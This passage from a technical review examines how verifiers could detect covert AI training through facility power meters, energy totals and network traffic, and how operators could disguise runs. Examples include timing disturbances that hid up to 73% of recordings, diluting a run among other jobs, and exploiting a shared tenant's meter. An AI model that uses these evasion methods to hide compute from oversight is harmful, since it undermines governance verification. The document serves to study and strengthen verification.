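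The search band may be a bigger practical problem than the meter. It excludes cadences below 0.3 cycles a second, meaning iterations longer than about 3.3 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives one to ten seconds as the range for training on H100 chips, and Choukse and colleagues describe even slower cycles on some jobs. Some large runs could therefore miss the band without anyone trying to hide them. Kimpson and colleagues reply that a verifier can extend the band downward by using longer frames, and that slowing the cadence on purpose eventually makes learning less efficient. That penalty doesn't apply to a run whose normal iteration already takes eight seconds. Such a run's power would also vary at multiples of its main frequency, some of them inside the band, but the study did not test whether the tracker would find those.

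### Operators who try to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator controls everything behind the meter and knows the detector and its threshold. They tested eight ways of disguising a run, in four classes: disturbing its timing, shifting its cadence, reshaping its power within each cycle, and mixing it with other load. They treat a fifth class, degrading the signal before it reaches the meter, as part of the meter's requirements.

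The tracker detected at least 95% of recordings in 43 of the 46 settings tested across the eight methods. The three exceptions all disturbed timing. One hid 12% of recordings but made training take 4.8 times as long, another hid 24% but made it take 2.6 times as long, and the third hid 55% without slowing the chips. The fixed-frequency tests were far easier to defeat, and one method hid 88% of recordings from them with no loss of speed.

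A stronger variant of that third setting hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, again without slowing the chips, but the model learns less from the same amount of computing. To measure this, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens, or pieces of text, three times for each schedule. Disguised training needed 93% more computing than normal training to reach the same prediction error. It still needed 81% more after they tuned the settings separately for each kind of training.

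Kimpson and colleagues leave open whether the penalty would be similar for the largest models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters. They also tried only a limited number of schedules, so one with a smaller penalty may exist. If the penalty holds at that scale, it also helps the verifier because the extra computing uses more power. A run that would otherwise take 45 megawatts for 90 days would need about 87 megawatts over the same period, which would be much easier to detect in the site's total.

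Hiding a training run also carried a large penalty in tests on real hardware, though these used a sensor beside the chip and different methods of disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested four methods on one Nvidia H200, and the methods reduced its training speed by between 28% and 69%.

### A day of readings

A method that hides 73% of five-minute recordings still exposes the other 27%, so a verifier can pool the evidence from a whole day. Doing that without piling up false alarms takes some care. Kimpson and colleagues compare the score of each recording with 5,000 scores from simulated innocent sites. The result is a p-value, roughly the share of innocent scores at least as high. They convert it into a number

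e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply these numbers together as the day goes on. At an innocent site p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the average value of e exactly 1, so the product has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. The alarm goes off at that level.

A recording with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five in a row are enough for an alarm. A recording with p = 1 halves the product. The smallest possible p is 1/5,001, which multiplies the product by 35, so an alarm takes at least two recordings, or ten minutes.

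Three of 2,000 simulated innocent sites (0.15%) set off an alarm within a day, close to the intended 0.1%. At the intended rate, a verifier monitoring a hundred sites should expect about one false alarm every ten days.

Against the strongest disguise, the test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The 26 of 200 runs it missed all had cadences at which the disguise works unusually well. For 25 of them, the product did not grow on average, so this test would not catch them however long it ran. The other timing method that had hidden 55% of recordings failed over a longer period, and the test caught every run within six hours.

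The guarantee assumes that an innocent site's false alarms are independent from one recording to the next. A real site might run the same unusual but lawful workload for weeks, and the product would then include the same mistake many times. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge this and say a verifier would have to calibrate the test on the site's own recordings.

### What the result implies for a small job

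The largest disguised run in these tests accounted for 90% of the site's peak power, while the 700-chip job accounted for 1%. Kimpson and colleagues also tested smaller shares, a form of hiding they call dilution, but only down to 20%. The tracker detected every recording at every share they tried.

The power removed from the dominant run went to the eight background jobs, not to serving, and their power draw also pulses. The table shows each job's share of peak power multiplied by the average drop in the Ko and Zhu model.

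| Job | Share in the standard site | Swing | Share in the most diluted site | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant training run | 90% | 27% | 20% | 6% |
| Each of four fine-tuning jobs | 1.25% | 1% | 10% | 8% |
| Each of four small training jobs | 1.25% | 0.4% | 10% | 3% |

In the most diluted site, each fine-tuning job has a larger power swing than the run the verifier is looking for. The tracker finds one path but can't identify the job that produced it, so perfect detection at a 20% share doesn't show that the tracker was following the dominant run.

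A covert job that draws 1% of peak power would swing by 0.3%, less than any of the eight jobs the simulated compliant site is allowed to run. If the verifier sets the alarm threshold high enough that those eight don't trigger it, a ninth, weaker job probably won't either.

If the serving load keeps running, it also makes detection harder. Kimpson and colleagues model it as one instance with large fluctuations, although the combined fluctuation of many independent replicas would grow only as the square root of their number. With their figures, the serving fluctuation within a single bin has a standard deviation of about 4.6% of the site's peak power. The standard deviation of the 1% job's entire rhythm is at most 0.15%, about thirty times smaller, so the tracker would almost certainly miss the job.

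Kimpson and colleagues offer the loud serving load as a deliberately difficult test, which it is when serving and the covert job share a meter. In their main comparison the two don't share one, and the loud load probably makes the tracker's task easier in one way, because it masks the rhythms of the eight lawful jobs at the compliant site. Each job's power varies by less than 0.5% of the site's peak, far below the 4.6%. In the study's own check, calibrating the threshold without any background jobs changed the detection rates by at most two percentage points, which fits this explanation.

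With 10,000 independent replicas, the serving fluctuation in one bin would shrink from 4.6% to about 0.05%. A covert job using 1% of the power might then be visible, but so would every lawful fine-tuning job. The score measures how far a rhythm stands above its surroundings, not how many megawatts produce it, so a fine-tuning job using 1.25% of the power could set off an alarm meant for a run using 90%. Steadier serving power therefore makes small jobs easier to detect, but it also makes it more important to identify who is running them.

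Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that where an agreement allows fine-tuning or small training runs, the tracker would find their rhythms too. They say the energy reading is needed to work out which run produced a rhythm and how large that run is. The tracker doesn't use that reading, and the same team's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found it to be only a weak limit on hidden computing. A site-wide energy reading would probably help more with estimating a run's size than with identifying the run, since it is also a total across workloads.

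The rhythms of different jobs can also overlap. Random variation between iterations spreads a rhythm near one cycle per second over about one frequency bin. If four lawful training jobs and a covert one each have a rhythm chosen at random between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second, the covert job falls within one bin of at least one lawful job about 40% of the time. The verifier might then mistake the two jobs for one.

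### Regular loads that are not training

The tracker looks for a regular cycle, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that train nothing but have a similar rhythm:

- a program that does all the work of training and then discards the result
- one that calculates corrections to a model without applying them
- an unrelated program that repeats in a loop
- a power controller that switches up and down
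- inference requests that arrive in regular waves

Of the three classifiers used in this test, two combine the tracker's score with several other measures, and the third uses the shape of the power trace. All three labeled each of these loads as training in at least 97% of recordings.

The figure is of limited use because the researchers made the first three loads with the training simulator itself, two of them after small changes. In the simulation, the program that discards its result is identical to training, so no classifier could have told them apart. The test shows that false matches are possible, but not how often they would occur at a real site.

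There is some evidence that real sites would show regular power swings that don't come from training. On a single Nvidia A100, the researchers measured a regular component at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, inside the search band. The chip's own power management produced it whenever the load varied. They expect it to matter less on a large site, because the controllers of separate chips should not stay in step. Batch inference is more worrying because it may run in synchronized rounds, and servers that only process prompts are also a concern. Data centers have ordinary commercial reasons to use both. Mughees and colleagues describe the variation in inference power as random and not caused by a scheduler, which supports using the simulated serving load for chat traffic. Their description doesn't fit a batch job that a scheduler starts on a thousand servers at once.

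Kimpson and colleagues suggest copying gravitational-wave astronomers, who list the frequencies their instruments produce and discard any signal that matches. A verifier could keep such a list for each site, but would need access to the hardware to compile it, and would also ignore real training at the listed frequencies. A faster meter would not solve this problem, because any detector that sees only the power trace will treat two loads with the same trace alike.

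They also argue that an operator with something to hide would have no reason to imitate training. That is true, but compliant operators would still have to deal with the false alarms.

### Simulated readings and measured ones

Kimpson and colleagues call the use of simulated data their main limitation. They defend the training half of the simulation by citing the published measurements behind Ko and Zhu's figures. They also had an A100, but considered it a worse guide to a whole site than the simulation because a single chip doesn't wait for other chips. The A100 drew about 370 watts, varying by only a few watts with each iteration.

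That defense is partly reasonable. The power readings that Choukse and colleagues published came from a large training job on racks of H100 chips, so the rhythm is real. It is less certain that the rhythm can be scaled up to a whole site. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) warns that models of a single job and models of a whole facility seldom agree, and that a model calibrated on a single job fails for a whole facility. *Modal Analysis of Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data Center-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) also relies on synthetic loads, because real-time readings from the grid connections of AI data centers are not public. Citing published work on large models, it lets each phase of an iteration last 2 to 30 seconds, which would make most cycles too slow for the tracker's band.

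The inference half has less support because Kimpson and colleagues based it on published descriptions of how serving software behaves and never compared it with recorded power. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) instead builds its serving load by adding up many recordings from separate replicas, each with a random starting time, because scaling up a single recording would be less realistic.

Some of the missing checks could be done with existing power readings. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses records from a cluster of 224 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with two GPUs in each. The records include the power of every GPU assigned to a job, measured ten times a second, and the scheduler's log of which job ran where. Anyone could add up those readings, run the tracker on the total and compare its alarms with the log. However, the data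 are from 2021 and leave out cooling and conversion losses, and most of the jobs were probably very different from modern language-model workloads. Vercellino and colleagues have published readings, also taken ten times a second, for training on up to 16 servers and for inference. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) includes readings for fine-tuning on four H100s and inference on one, some taken every 20 milliseconds. Either of these last two datasets could be used to test whether real serving power is as free of rhythm as simulated serving power.

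Nobody appears to have tested detection with an external meter on several chips at once. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded one H200, and *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* also used a single GPU. The newest measured test, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), used a current probe clamped around the supply cable of one H200.

Kimpson changed that test to detect any departure from the declared work, rather than training specifically. He fitted a model only to reference recordings of idling and inference, so that anything else would raise an alarm. Over 23.4 hours of recordings, the model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

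This approach handles false matches by including the workloads that cause them in the reference, which requires the operator's declarations to be complete and honest. When Kimpson and colleagues left a declared workload out of the reference, the alarm either stayed on almost constantly or, in one arrangement, missed every hidden episode without any sign of a fault. References also go out of date quickly. With one recorded in a few minutes on a single day, the alarm flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. A chat service on one chip is also much easier to record in full than everything a 100-megawatt site might lawfully run. The team plans to record training on many GPUs with an external meter, but did not yet have the hardware.

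## How much computation an energy total can hide

To enforce a cap on computing, a verifier needs to know how much computation a training run did, which even a detector that never missed a run wouldn't show. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, examines how well a measured energy total can supply that figure. It defines β as the largest amount of undeclared computation consistent with the total, divided by the amount the machine could do in the same period at full speed in the declared number format (the way a chip stores each number, for example in 32, 16 or 8 bits). A β of 0.1 means that the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to a tenth of the machine's capacity.

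Unlike the cadence tracker's score, β depends only on the energy total. It counts all operations alike, whether they train a model, serve one or do something else.

Kimpson and colleagues assume a perfect meter that the operator cannot forge, so measurement noise adds nothing to β and measuring for longer doesn't reduce β. They also assume that the declared work really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm.

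### Energy per operation

The chip's power draw P at any moment is

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ is the overhead. If r were constant and the verifier knew the overhead, it could subtract P₀, divide by r and have its answer. But a chip uses energy whenever its circuits switch between 0 and 1, so r depends on how many circuits an operation involves, how many of them switch, and the square of the supply voltage.

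To see how much r varies, Kimpson and colleagues had an Nvidia A100 multiply 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, which takes about 17 billion operations per multiplication. They tried 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. To isolate one factor, they held the other two fixed and compared the setting that used the most energy with the one that used the least.

| What varies | Energy per operation, most expensive against cheapest |
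|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times |
| Data values | 1.88 times |
| Memory use | 1.04 times |
| Voltage | about 1.5 times (assumed, not measured) |

The most efficient combination used 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and the least efficient used 19.5. A hundred joules could therefore have powered 127 trillion operations with the first or 5 trillion with the second.

Data values also affect power use, which is perhaps the least expected effect. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* that the same matrix multiplication on an A100 could draw up to 67% more power depending only on the numbers in the matrices. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that random numbers made the calculation about 4% slower than identical ones, raising the difference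 in energy per operation to about 74%. It cites later experiments in which power changed by nearly 40% while the running time stayed the same, so timing the work would not reveal the difference.

Memory use mattered little in this test, but it could matter a great deal for serving. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which estimates the energy of inference on H100 chips, uses 0.52 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 11.68 for each bit the chip fetches from memory. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 360 operations. A large matrix multiplication reuses each number about 2,000 times, so fetching adds little energy per operation. A server that generates text for a single user performs only two operations for each parameter it fetches, so by the same figures each operation takes about 94 picojoules, including the fetching. With 100 users at once, each fetch supports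 200 operations, and the energy per operation falls to about 1.5 picojoules. A verifier who knew how many operations a serving fleet performed, but not how it grouped the requests, would have to allow for a very wide range of energy.

The voltage factor is the weakest of the four numbers. Chips raise their voltage to run at higher clock speeds, and *GreenLLM* (2025), a paper on saving energy in serving, treats voltage as roughly proportional to clock speed. Energy per operation should therefore fall at lower speeds, at least until the extra energy used by running longer outweighs the saving. On the small chips measured in *Pagoda* (2025), energy per operation was lowest at a medium clock speed. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found that H100 and H200 chips generally did more work per watt under stricter power limits.

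Kimpson and colleagues could not set the clock speed on their computing cluster, and it stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026) gives the A100's full range as 210 to 1,410 megahertz. Kimpson and colleagues' measurements therefore cover about the top 6% of that range. The factor of 1.5 is based on the voltage varying by 10% in either direction, and a wider voltage range would make the factor larger.

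### Deriving the bound

Over a whole observation period, the energy total E has three parts:

E = r_dec C_dec + r_cov C_cov + E₀

C_dec and C_cov are the numbers of declared and covert operations, r_dec and r_cov are the average energy used per operation of each kind, and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier measures only the total energy, E. It has the operator's figure for C_dec, and it knows that each declared operation uses between r_lo and r_hi and that the overhead lies within a range of width ΔE₀.

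An honest operator could use as much as r_hi C_dec plus the highest possible overhead, so the verifier has no grounds for an alarm below that level. But the declared work may really have cost only r_lo per operation, and the overhead may have been at its lowest. In that case, the energy available for covert work without an alarm is

(r_hi − r_lo) C_dec + ΔE₀

Dividing this energy by r_cov, the least energy a covert operation can use, gives the largest number of hidden operations that energy could power.

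Let C_max be the number of operations the machine could perform in the declared format over the whole period, and let h be the declared utilization, C_dec/C_max. Dividing by C_max turns the number of hidden operations into a fraction of capacity:

h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov C_max)

Covert work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. The chip may run faster in the covert job's number format than in the declared one, and γ is the ratio of the two peak speeds. Hidden work can therefore never exceed (1 − h)γ. The bound is whichever limit is smaller:

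β(h) = min[h(r_hi − r_lo)/r_cov + ΔE₀/(r_cov C_max), (1 − h)γ]

The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work means more energy that the verifier can't account for exactly. The time limit falls with h, because a busier chip has less time for other work. The worst case for the verifier is the utilization at which the two limits are equal.

### The worst case on an A100

In the main example, the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the verifier has confirmed that format. The covert work uses 8-bit integer arithmetic, which is the fastest on the chip and uses the least energy per operation.

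| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| r_lo, r_hi | Lowest and highest energy per declared operation | 1.10 and 2.19 pJ |
| r_cov | Lowest energy per covert operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔE₀ | Uncertainty in overhead energy | 41.2 W times the length of the period |
| C_max | Capacity in 16-bit operations | 312 trillion a second times the length of the period |
| γ | Peak 8-bit speed divided by peak 16-bit speed | 2 |

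To estimate r_cov, Kimpson and colleagues added known amounts of extra 8-bit work to a fixed ten-second period and measured how much the energy rose with each addition. This method excludes the chip's idle power, which dividing total energy by operations would have attributed partly to the added work. For the overhead range, they took 25 readings with no declared work running, which fell between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, and widened that range by 5% at each end to allow for sensor error.

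At 42% utilization, the declared work is 131 trillion operations a second, which could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. The verifier therefore can't account for 143 watts, and overhead raises that to 184. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, 184 watts could power about 361 trillion operations a second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The time limit gives the same ratio, since the chip could run at double speed for the remaining 58% of the period. The ratio can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations faster than the 16-bit operations that define its capacity.

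Kimpson and colleagues also showed on a real A100 that at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity can stay hidden, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The gap exists partly because the formula sets every uncertain quantity to its extreme at once, which may be impossible in a real run. The formula also uses the chip's published peak speeds. With the speeds the researchers' own programs reached, the upper figure would be 0.91.

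A utilization of 42% is ordinary for training. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of training runs, puts typical utilization for large runs at 30–50%. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) consider 35–50% healthy in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper from NVIDIA, though training on NVIDIA's own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. By the A100 figures, β is 0.69 at 20% utilization and at least 1.0 from 35% to 50%. A verifier therefore can't assume the worst case is rare.

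Newer chips probably make the bound looser. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured about 1,930 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 7,700 trillion in 4-bit on Blackwell chips, which makes γ about 4. If nothing else in the formula changed, the worst case would rise from 1.16 to 1.56. The energy terms would change too, but nobody appears to have measured them on these chips for this purpose.

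### What narrows the bound

The figure of 1.16 assumes that the verifier has checked the declared number format. Kimpson and colleagues then add more checks and assumptions, each on top of the last.

| Added check or assumption | Effect on the formula | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| Number format checked | Starting point | 1.16 |
| Verifier re-runs the declared work at the operator's clock speed | r_hi − r_lo falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
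| Covert work costs at least as much as a measured piece of a language model | r_cov rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip has a program and data loaded throughout | Overhead range narrows from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

The verifier re-runs the declared work on its own hardware with the same data and measures how much energy each operation takes. The remaining uncertainty is the difference between its chips and the operator's. Three other A100s gave results within 2–3% of each other, and Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 picojoules. They did not test different chip models, firmware or cooling. If the gap were 0.2 picojoules, which they suggest for chips from different makers, the worst case would rise from 0.34 to 0.54.

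The gap is only this small if the verifier knows the operator's clock speed. Suppose the verifier re-runs all the declared work and measures 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the assumed factor of 1.5 is right, an operator running at a lower clock speed and voltage could have used a third less energy, or 1.46 picojoules. The uncertainty is then 0.73 picojoules, and the formula gives a β of 0.99, down only slightly from 1.16 before the re-run.

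No current method lets the verifier observe the clock speed reliably. A chip could report its own speed with proof that nobody had altered the report, or an agreement could require the operator to keep the speed constant. An antenna beside the rack might also detect the speed, because circuits give off radio waves at the frequency at which they switch. The lower figures in the table assume the verifier knows the clock speed, so they won't apply until one of these methods works.

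The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about how much energy the covert job uses per operation. The figure of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which is not useful work. To get a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of a trained language model, Pythia-6.9B, on real text, mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. It used 2.54 or 3.21 picojoules per operation, depending on the shape of the work. They adopt a cautious lower limit of 2.53 and say that other useful work may use less. They measured the layer only as it processed text, so the figure for training could also differ. The largest improvement in the table is therefore the hardest for a verifier to check, because the verifier can't re-run an undeclared job.

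The last reduction is small but easier to justify. The lowest overhead reading came from a chip on which no program had started, and a chip working through declared jobs can't draw so little power. With a program and data loaded, the lowest reading was 73.4 watts. Uncertainty about the overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining 0.059. A trusted measurement of the overhead would reduce the bound to 0.030.

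Kimpson and colleagues also consider a verifier who can assume that covert work uses 16-bit numbers, since they regard training an advanced model in 8-bit integers as impractical. The worst case is then 0.66 if the declared work is not re-run and 0.23 if it is. The 16-bit assumption is fair for the A100 but weaker for newer chips, which can do much of a training run in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

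All these figures also depend on a correct count of the declared operations, and the count can be wrong even when nobody is cheating. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 GPUs whose software reported a utilization of 54%, while counters on the chips showed 26%, because the software used a formula that didn't fit the model's design. In tests with known calculations, the counters were accurate to within two percentage points after a correction. But they do not distinguish between number formats, and the operator controls the chips that contain them.

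### From one chip to a shared site

Kimpson and colleagues do not give a version of the bound for multiple chips. Each chip has its own utilization and its own limit on spare time, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among chips and number formats. The amount of computation that could stay hidden depends on that choice, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to calculate it.

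Two A100s are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the declared work keeps one chip at 84% utilization and leaves the other idle. If each chip has its own meter, the busy one has time for hidden work equal to only 0.32 of a chip's capacity. The idle one has plenty of time, but its overhead can explain only 0.26. The total is 0.58. If both chips share one meter, the uncertainty about the busy chip's energy can also cover work on the idle chip. The total is then 2.31, four times as much, although the hardware and the declared work are the same. (This arithmetic applies the A100 values directly, and is an illustration and not a result from the paper.)

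Moving the meter from the chip to the facility feed adds more uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues read energy from a sensor on the chip, whereas a meter at the feed also measures conversion losses and cooling. Mughees and colleagues estimate that between 77% and 85% of the power reaches the chip, so a chip that draws 400 watts would account for 471 to 519 watts at the feed, before cooling. This 49-watt range is wider than the whole overhead range in the original calculation. If the verifier knew the losses no more precisely than this, the lowest figure in the table would double from 0.059 to 0.12.

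An unrelated tenant can add far more to ΔE₀. Suppose tenant A has 10,000 A100s and cooperates fully, so that all the conditions for 0.059 hold. Tenant B runs an ordinary business on the same feed, is not part of the agreement and declares nothing. The verifier knows only the maximum B's equipment could draw, so the whole range from zero to that maximum goes into ΔE₀.

| Most that tenant B could draw | Worst-case β for tenant A | Hidden operations over 90 days |
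|---|---|---|
| No tenant B | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 MW | 0.18 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 MW | 0.31 | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 MW | 0.56 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

These figures are simplified by treating tenant A's chips as one large machine. At 4 megawatts, B could draw about as much power as all of A's chips running at full power, and the hidden work could exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Tenant A has done nothing differently, and further checks on A's work would not help.

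Only the uncertainty about B's draw matters here, not its size. If the verifier knew that B always used between 3.9 and 4 megawatts, only 0.1 megawatts would go into ΔE₀. A separate meter on B's racks would reduce the uncertainty further and bring A's bound back to almost 0.059.

That meter would not show what B is doing. If B's racks contain accelerators, B could be running the undeclared job. Over 90 days, 1 megawatt would power 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations at 2.53 picojoules each, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ at 0.51 picojoules. An inspection that found no accelerators in B's racks would largely rule this out, because ordinary processors have too little capacity for a large training run. The meter would still be needed, because even a tenant that cannot train anything adds uncertainty to the shared total.

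### Estimating operations on two V100s

When operators cooperate, estimates of computation can be much better than these bounds suggest. Epoch AI usually calculates operations from the number of chips and their running time, as in the 100-megawatt example, and assumes a utilization. For an image model that took 2,500 days of V100 time, at 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilization, this gives 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Assuming 50% utilization would give 1.35 × 10²². A power reading might replace the assumed utilization.

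*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a summer fellowship project at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, tested this idea on a single-board computer. The average error over 21 small training workloads was 4.5%. The researcher then repeated the experiment with two V100s, older data-center chips joined by a fast link.

The V100 experiment measured the power of both GPUs, the activity of their memory, and the traffic between the GPUs. The estimator took the energy above an idle baseline and subtracted allowances for memory traffic, traffic between the chips, and fixed overhead. It then divided the remainder by the energy per operation to estimate the number of operations. The researcher fitted the allowances and the energy per operation to workloads with known operation counts.

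The workloads were small language models training on random text in 16-bit arithmetic. Of 91 designs, 88 kept both chips busy at least 80% of the time, and the researcher ran each of those 88 designs ten times. The researcher fitted the estimator on two-thirds of the designs and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 200 random splits.

| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and traffic between chips | 15.1% |
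| Power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three measurements | 10.4% |

Leaving out the two traffic measurements made the simple estimator more accurate. One likely reason is that the workloads all did similar arithmetic, so traffic added little information beyond power. The memory measurement was also crude, because it showed how often the memory was active and not how much data moved. The result is encouraging for a verifier who has only a power meter, but it may not hold for more varied workloads.

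The researcher also tried to mislead the estimators, using no more than twice the normal GPU time. Limiting the chips' power had almost no effect. Unusual training settings raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. With that error, a run estimated at 10²⁵ operations would have used 1.7 × 10²⁵. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on unaltered workloads but also the easiest to mislead. Interrupting a run could make the monitoring software record it as four separate jobs, which would matter under a per-run limit.

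An error of 10% is compatible with a β of 1.16 because the experiment removed most of the uncertainty that β allows for. The estimator was given the number format and the chip model, and it had been trained on similar workloads on the same two chips. It also used the chips' own sensors, which the operator would control at a real site. One person designed both the estimator and the attempts to mislead it, so an independent opponent might have found better ways to mislead it.

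The experiment also had no background load. All the energy above the idle baseline was used by one training job, and the researcher could measure that baseline by leaving the machine idle. On a shared feed, the baseline is instead the other tenants' draw, which changes while the job is running.

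## Network traffic: assigning shared links to jobs

The chips in a large training run have to exchange data at every step, so network measurements, unlike power and heat readings, can show which machines are working together. How much a verifier learns depends on whether it has byte counters or flow records.

A byte counter keeps a running total of the data passing through one switch port in one direction. Two successive readings give the link's throughput, as *On the IP Traffic Matrix Problem in Hybrid SDN/OSPF Networks* (2016) explains. A flow record describes one exchange between two machines. According to *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), it usually contains the start time, duration, size, source and destination addresses, and the switches along the way.

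Counters are cheap, and nearly every switch has them. But according to slides from the University of Adelaide (2004), they show only how heavily a link is used, not what kind of traffic it carries, and operators typically read them at intervals of more than a minute. In *High-Resolution Measurement of Data Center Microbursts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017) took faster readings and found that over 70% of traffic bursts on the racks they studied lasted no more than tens of microseconds. A training run's exchange of data lasts far longer than that, so fast counters could pick up its rhythm, but they still wouldn't show which machines were exchanging the data.

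### Why totals do not show who talks to whom

A traffic matrix is a table of how much data each rack sends to every other rack. With 100 racks, the table has 9,900 entries, because each rack can send to 99 others. Counters on the racks' connections to the rest of the network give only 200 totals, the amounts of data each rack sent and received.

Suppose four racks each send 1 terabit a second and receive the same amount. Racks 1 and 2 might be running one job, and racks 3 and 4 another. Racks 1 and 3 might be paired instead, or all four might be running a single job. Each rack's sent and received totals are the same in every case, so a verifier enforcing a limit on job size couldn't tell from them whether the largest job used two racks or four.

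Counters deeper in the network add more equations. If y is the list of measured link totals and x the list of unknown amounts on each route, then

y = Ax

where A is a table with a 1 wherever a route uses a link and a 0 elsewhere. But a data center network has many alternative routes between the same two racks, and each is another unknown. Hu, Qiao and Luo, in *ATME*, give the example of a simulated network with 500 links and 28,625 routes.

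An operator can measure one entry in the traffic matrix directly by changing the routing. *On the IP Traffic Matrix Problem in Hybrid SDN/OSPF Networks* starts with a small network that has three measured links and six unknown flows. The operator moves one flow onto a backup link that carries nothing else, and two readings of that link's counter give the flow's size. Measuring 9,900 pairs one at a time, at five minutes each, would take 34 days, and the verifier would have to trust the operator's routing changes.

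### Traffic-matrix estimation

The usual alternative is to start from a guess about who talks to whom and adjust it until it fits the counters. The most common guess is the gravity model, which assumes that each rack divides its traffic among the others in proportion to how much they receive:

traffic from i to j = (total sent by i) × (total received by j) / (total received by all racks except i)

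For the four racks, the model assigns a third of a terabit per second to every ordered pair, as if all four shared one job. These estimates already add up to the measured totals, so there is nothing to adjust. If the racks are actually running two separate jobs, the estimates are wrong, and an operator can't detect the error from the counters.

Internet providers had successfully estimated traffic matrices from counters for years when researchers tried the same methods in data centers. Kandula, Sengupta and colleagues (2009), in *The Nature of Data Center Traffic*, collected about a petabyte of logs over two months from a cluster of 1,500 servers used for data mining, and asked whether counters could have supplied the same traffic matrices. Qiao, Hu and Luo report in *Efficient Traffic Matrix Estimation for Data Center Networks* that counters could not. They attribute this to the many alternative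 routes and to the gravity model, which fits poorly because servers in a data center do not spread their traffic the way internet users do.

*Data Center Challenges*, a set of slides from the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), reports that 80% of traffic patterns lasted no more than 100 seconds. A counter read every five minutes would combine several patterns into one reading.

Later work improved the estimates in two ways. Qiao and colleagues showed that some useful sums can be calculated exactly from the counters. Suppose a group of racks connects to the rest of the site through the same middle-layer switches, and the racks send 60 terabits and receive 50 while 80 pass through those switches. Traffic that stays inside the group is counted in both of the racks' totals but only once in the middle layer's, so it comes to 60 + 50 − 80 = 30 terabits. The group therefore sent 30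 terabits to the rest of the site and received 20. If these two amounts were close to zero, the verifier could rule out a job that exchanged much data between this group and others.

ATME replaces the gravity model's estimate with one that assumes that machines rented by different customers don't exchange data or, in a private data center, that racks running the same services exchange the most data. On a real network of 10 racks and about 300 servers, it estimated about 80% of the traffic matrix entries accurately, compared with under 60% for two older methods.

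The improvement depends on the operator's records of who uses which machines. If an operator listed a covert job's racks under several customers, ATME would start by assuming no traffic between those racks. To simplify the problem, ATME also ignores links with very little use, which is sensible for managing a network but risky when looking for a small job. Hu and colleagues tested ordinary services such as databases and web pages. Training traffic is steadier and repeats, so it may be easier to estimate, but their results are not evidence of that.

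### Recovering training jobs from flow records

Flow records avoid most of this guesswork because they list both ends of each exchange. *LLMPrism* describes the most relevant system, built by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei's cloud business for a platform that rents GPUs to many customers. The platform's engineers know which machines each customer has rented, but not how many jobs the customer is running or on which of those machines. They wanted to find out why some jobs ran slowly, without asking customers to change their software.

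Large training jobs divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, copies of the model process different data and combine their gradients, the corrections to the model, at the end of each step. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold successive layers of the model and pass intermediate results along. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs split a single calculation, which takes so much communication that it usually stays inside one machine, where network switches can't measure its traffic.

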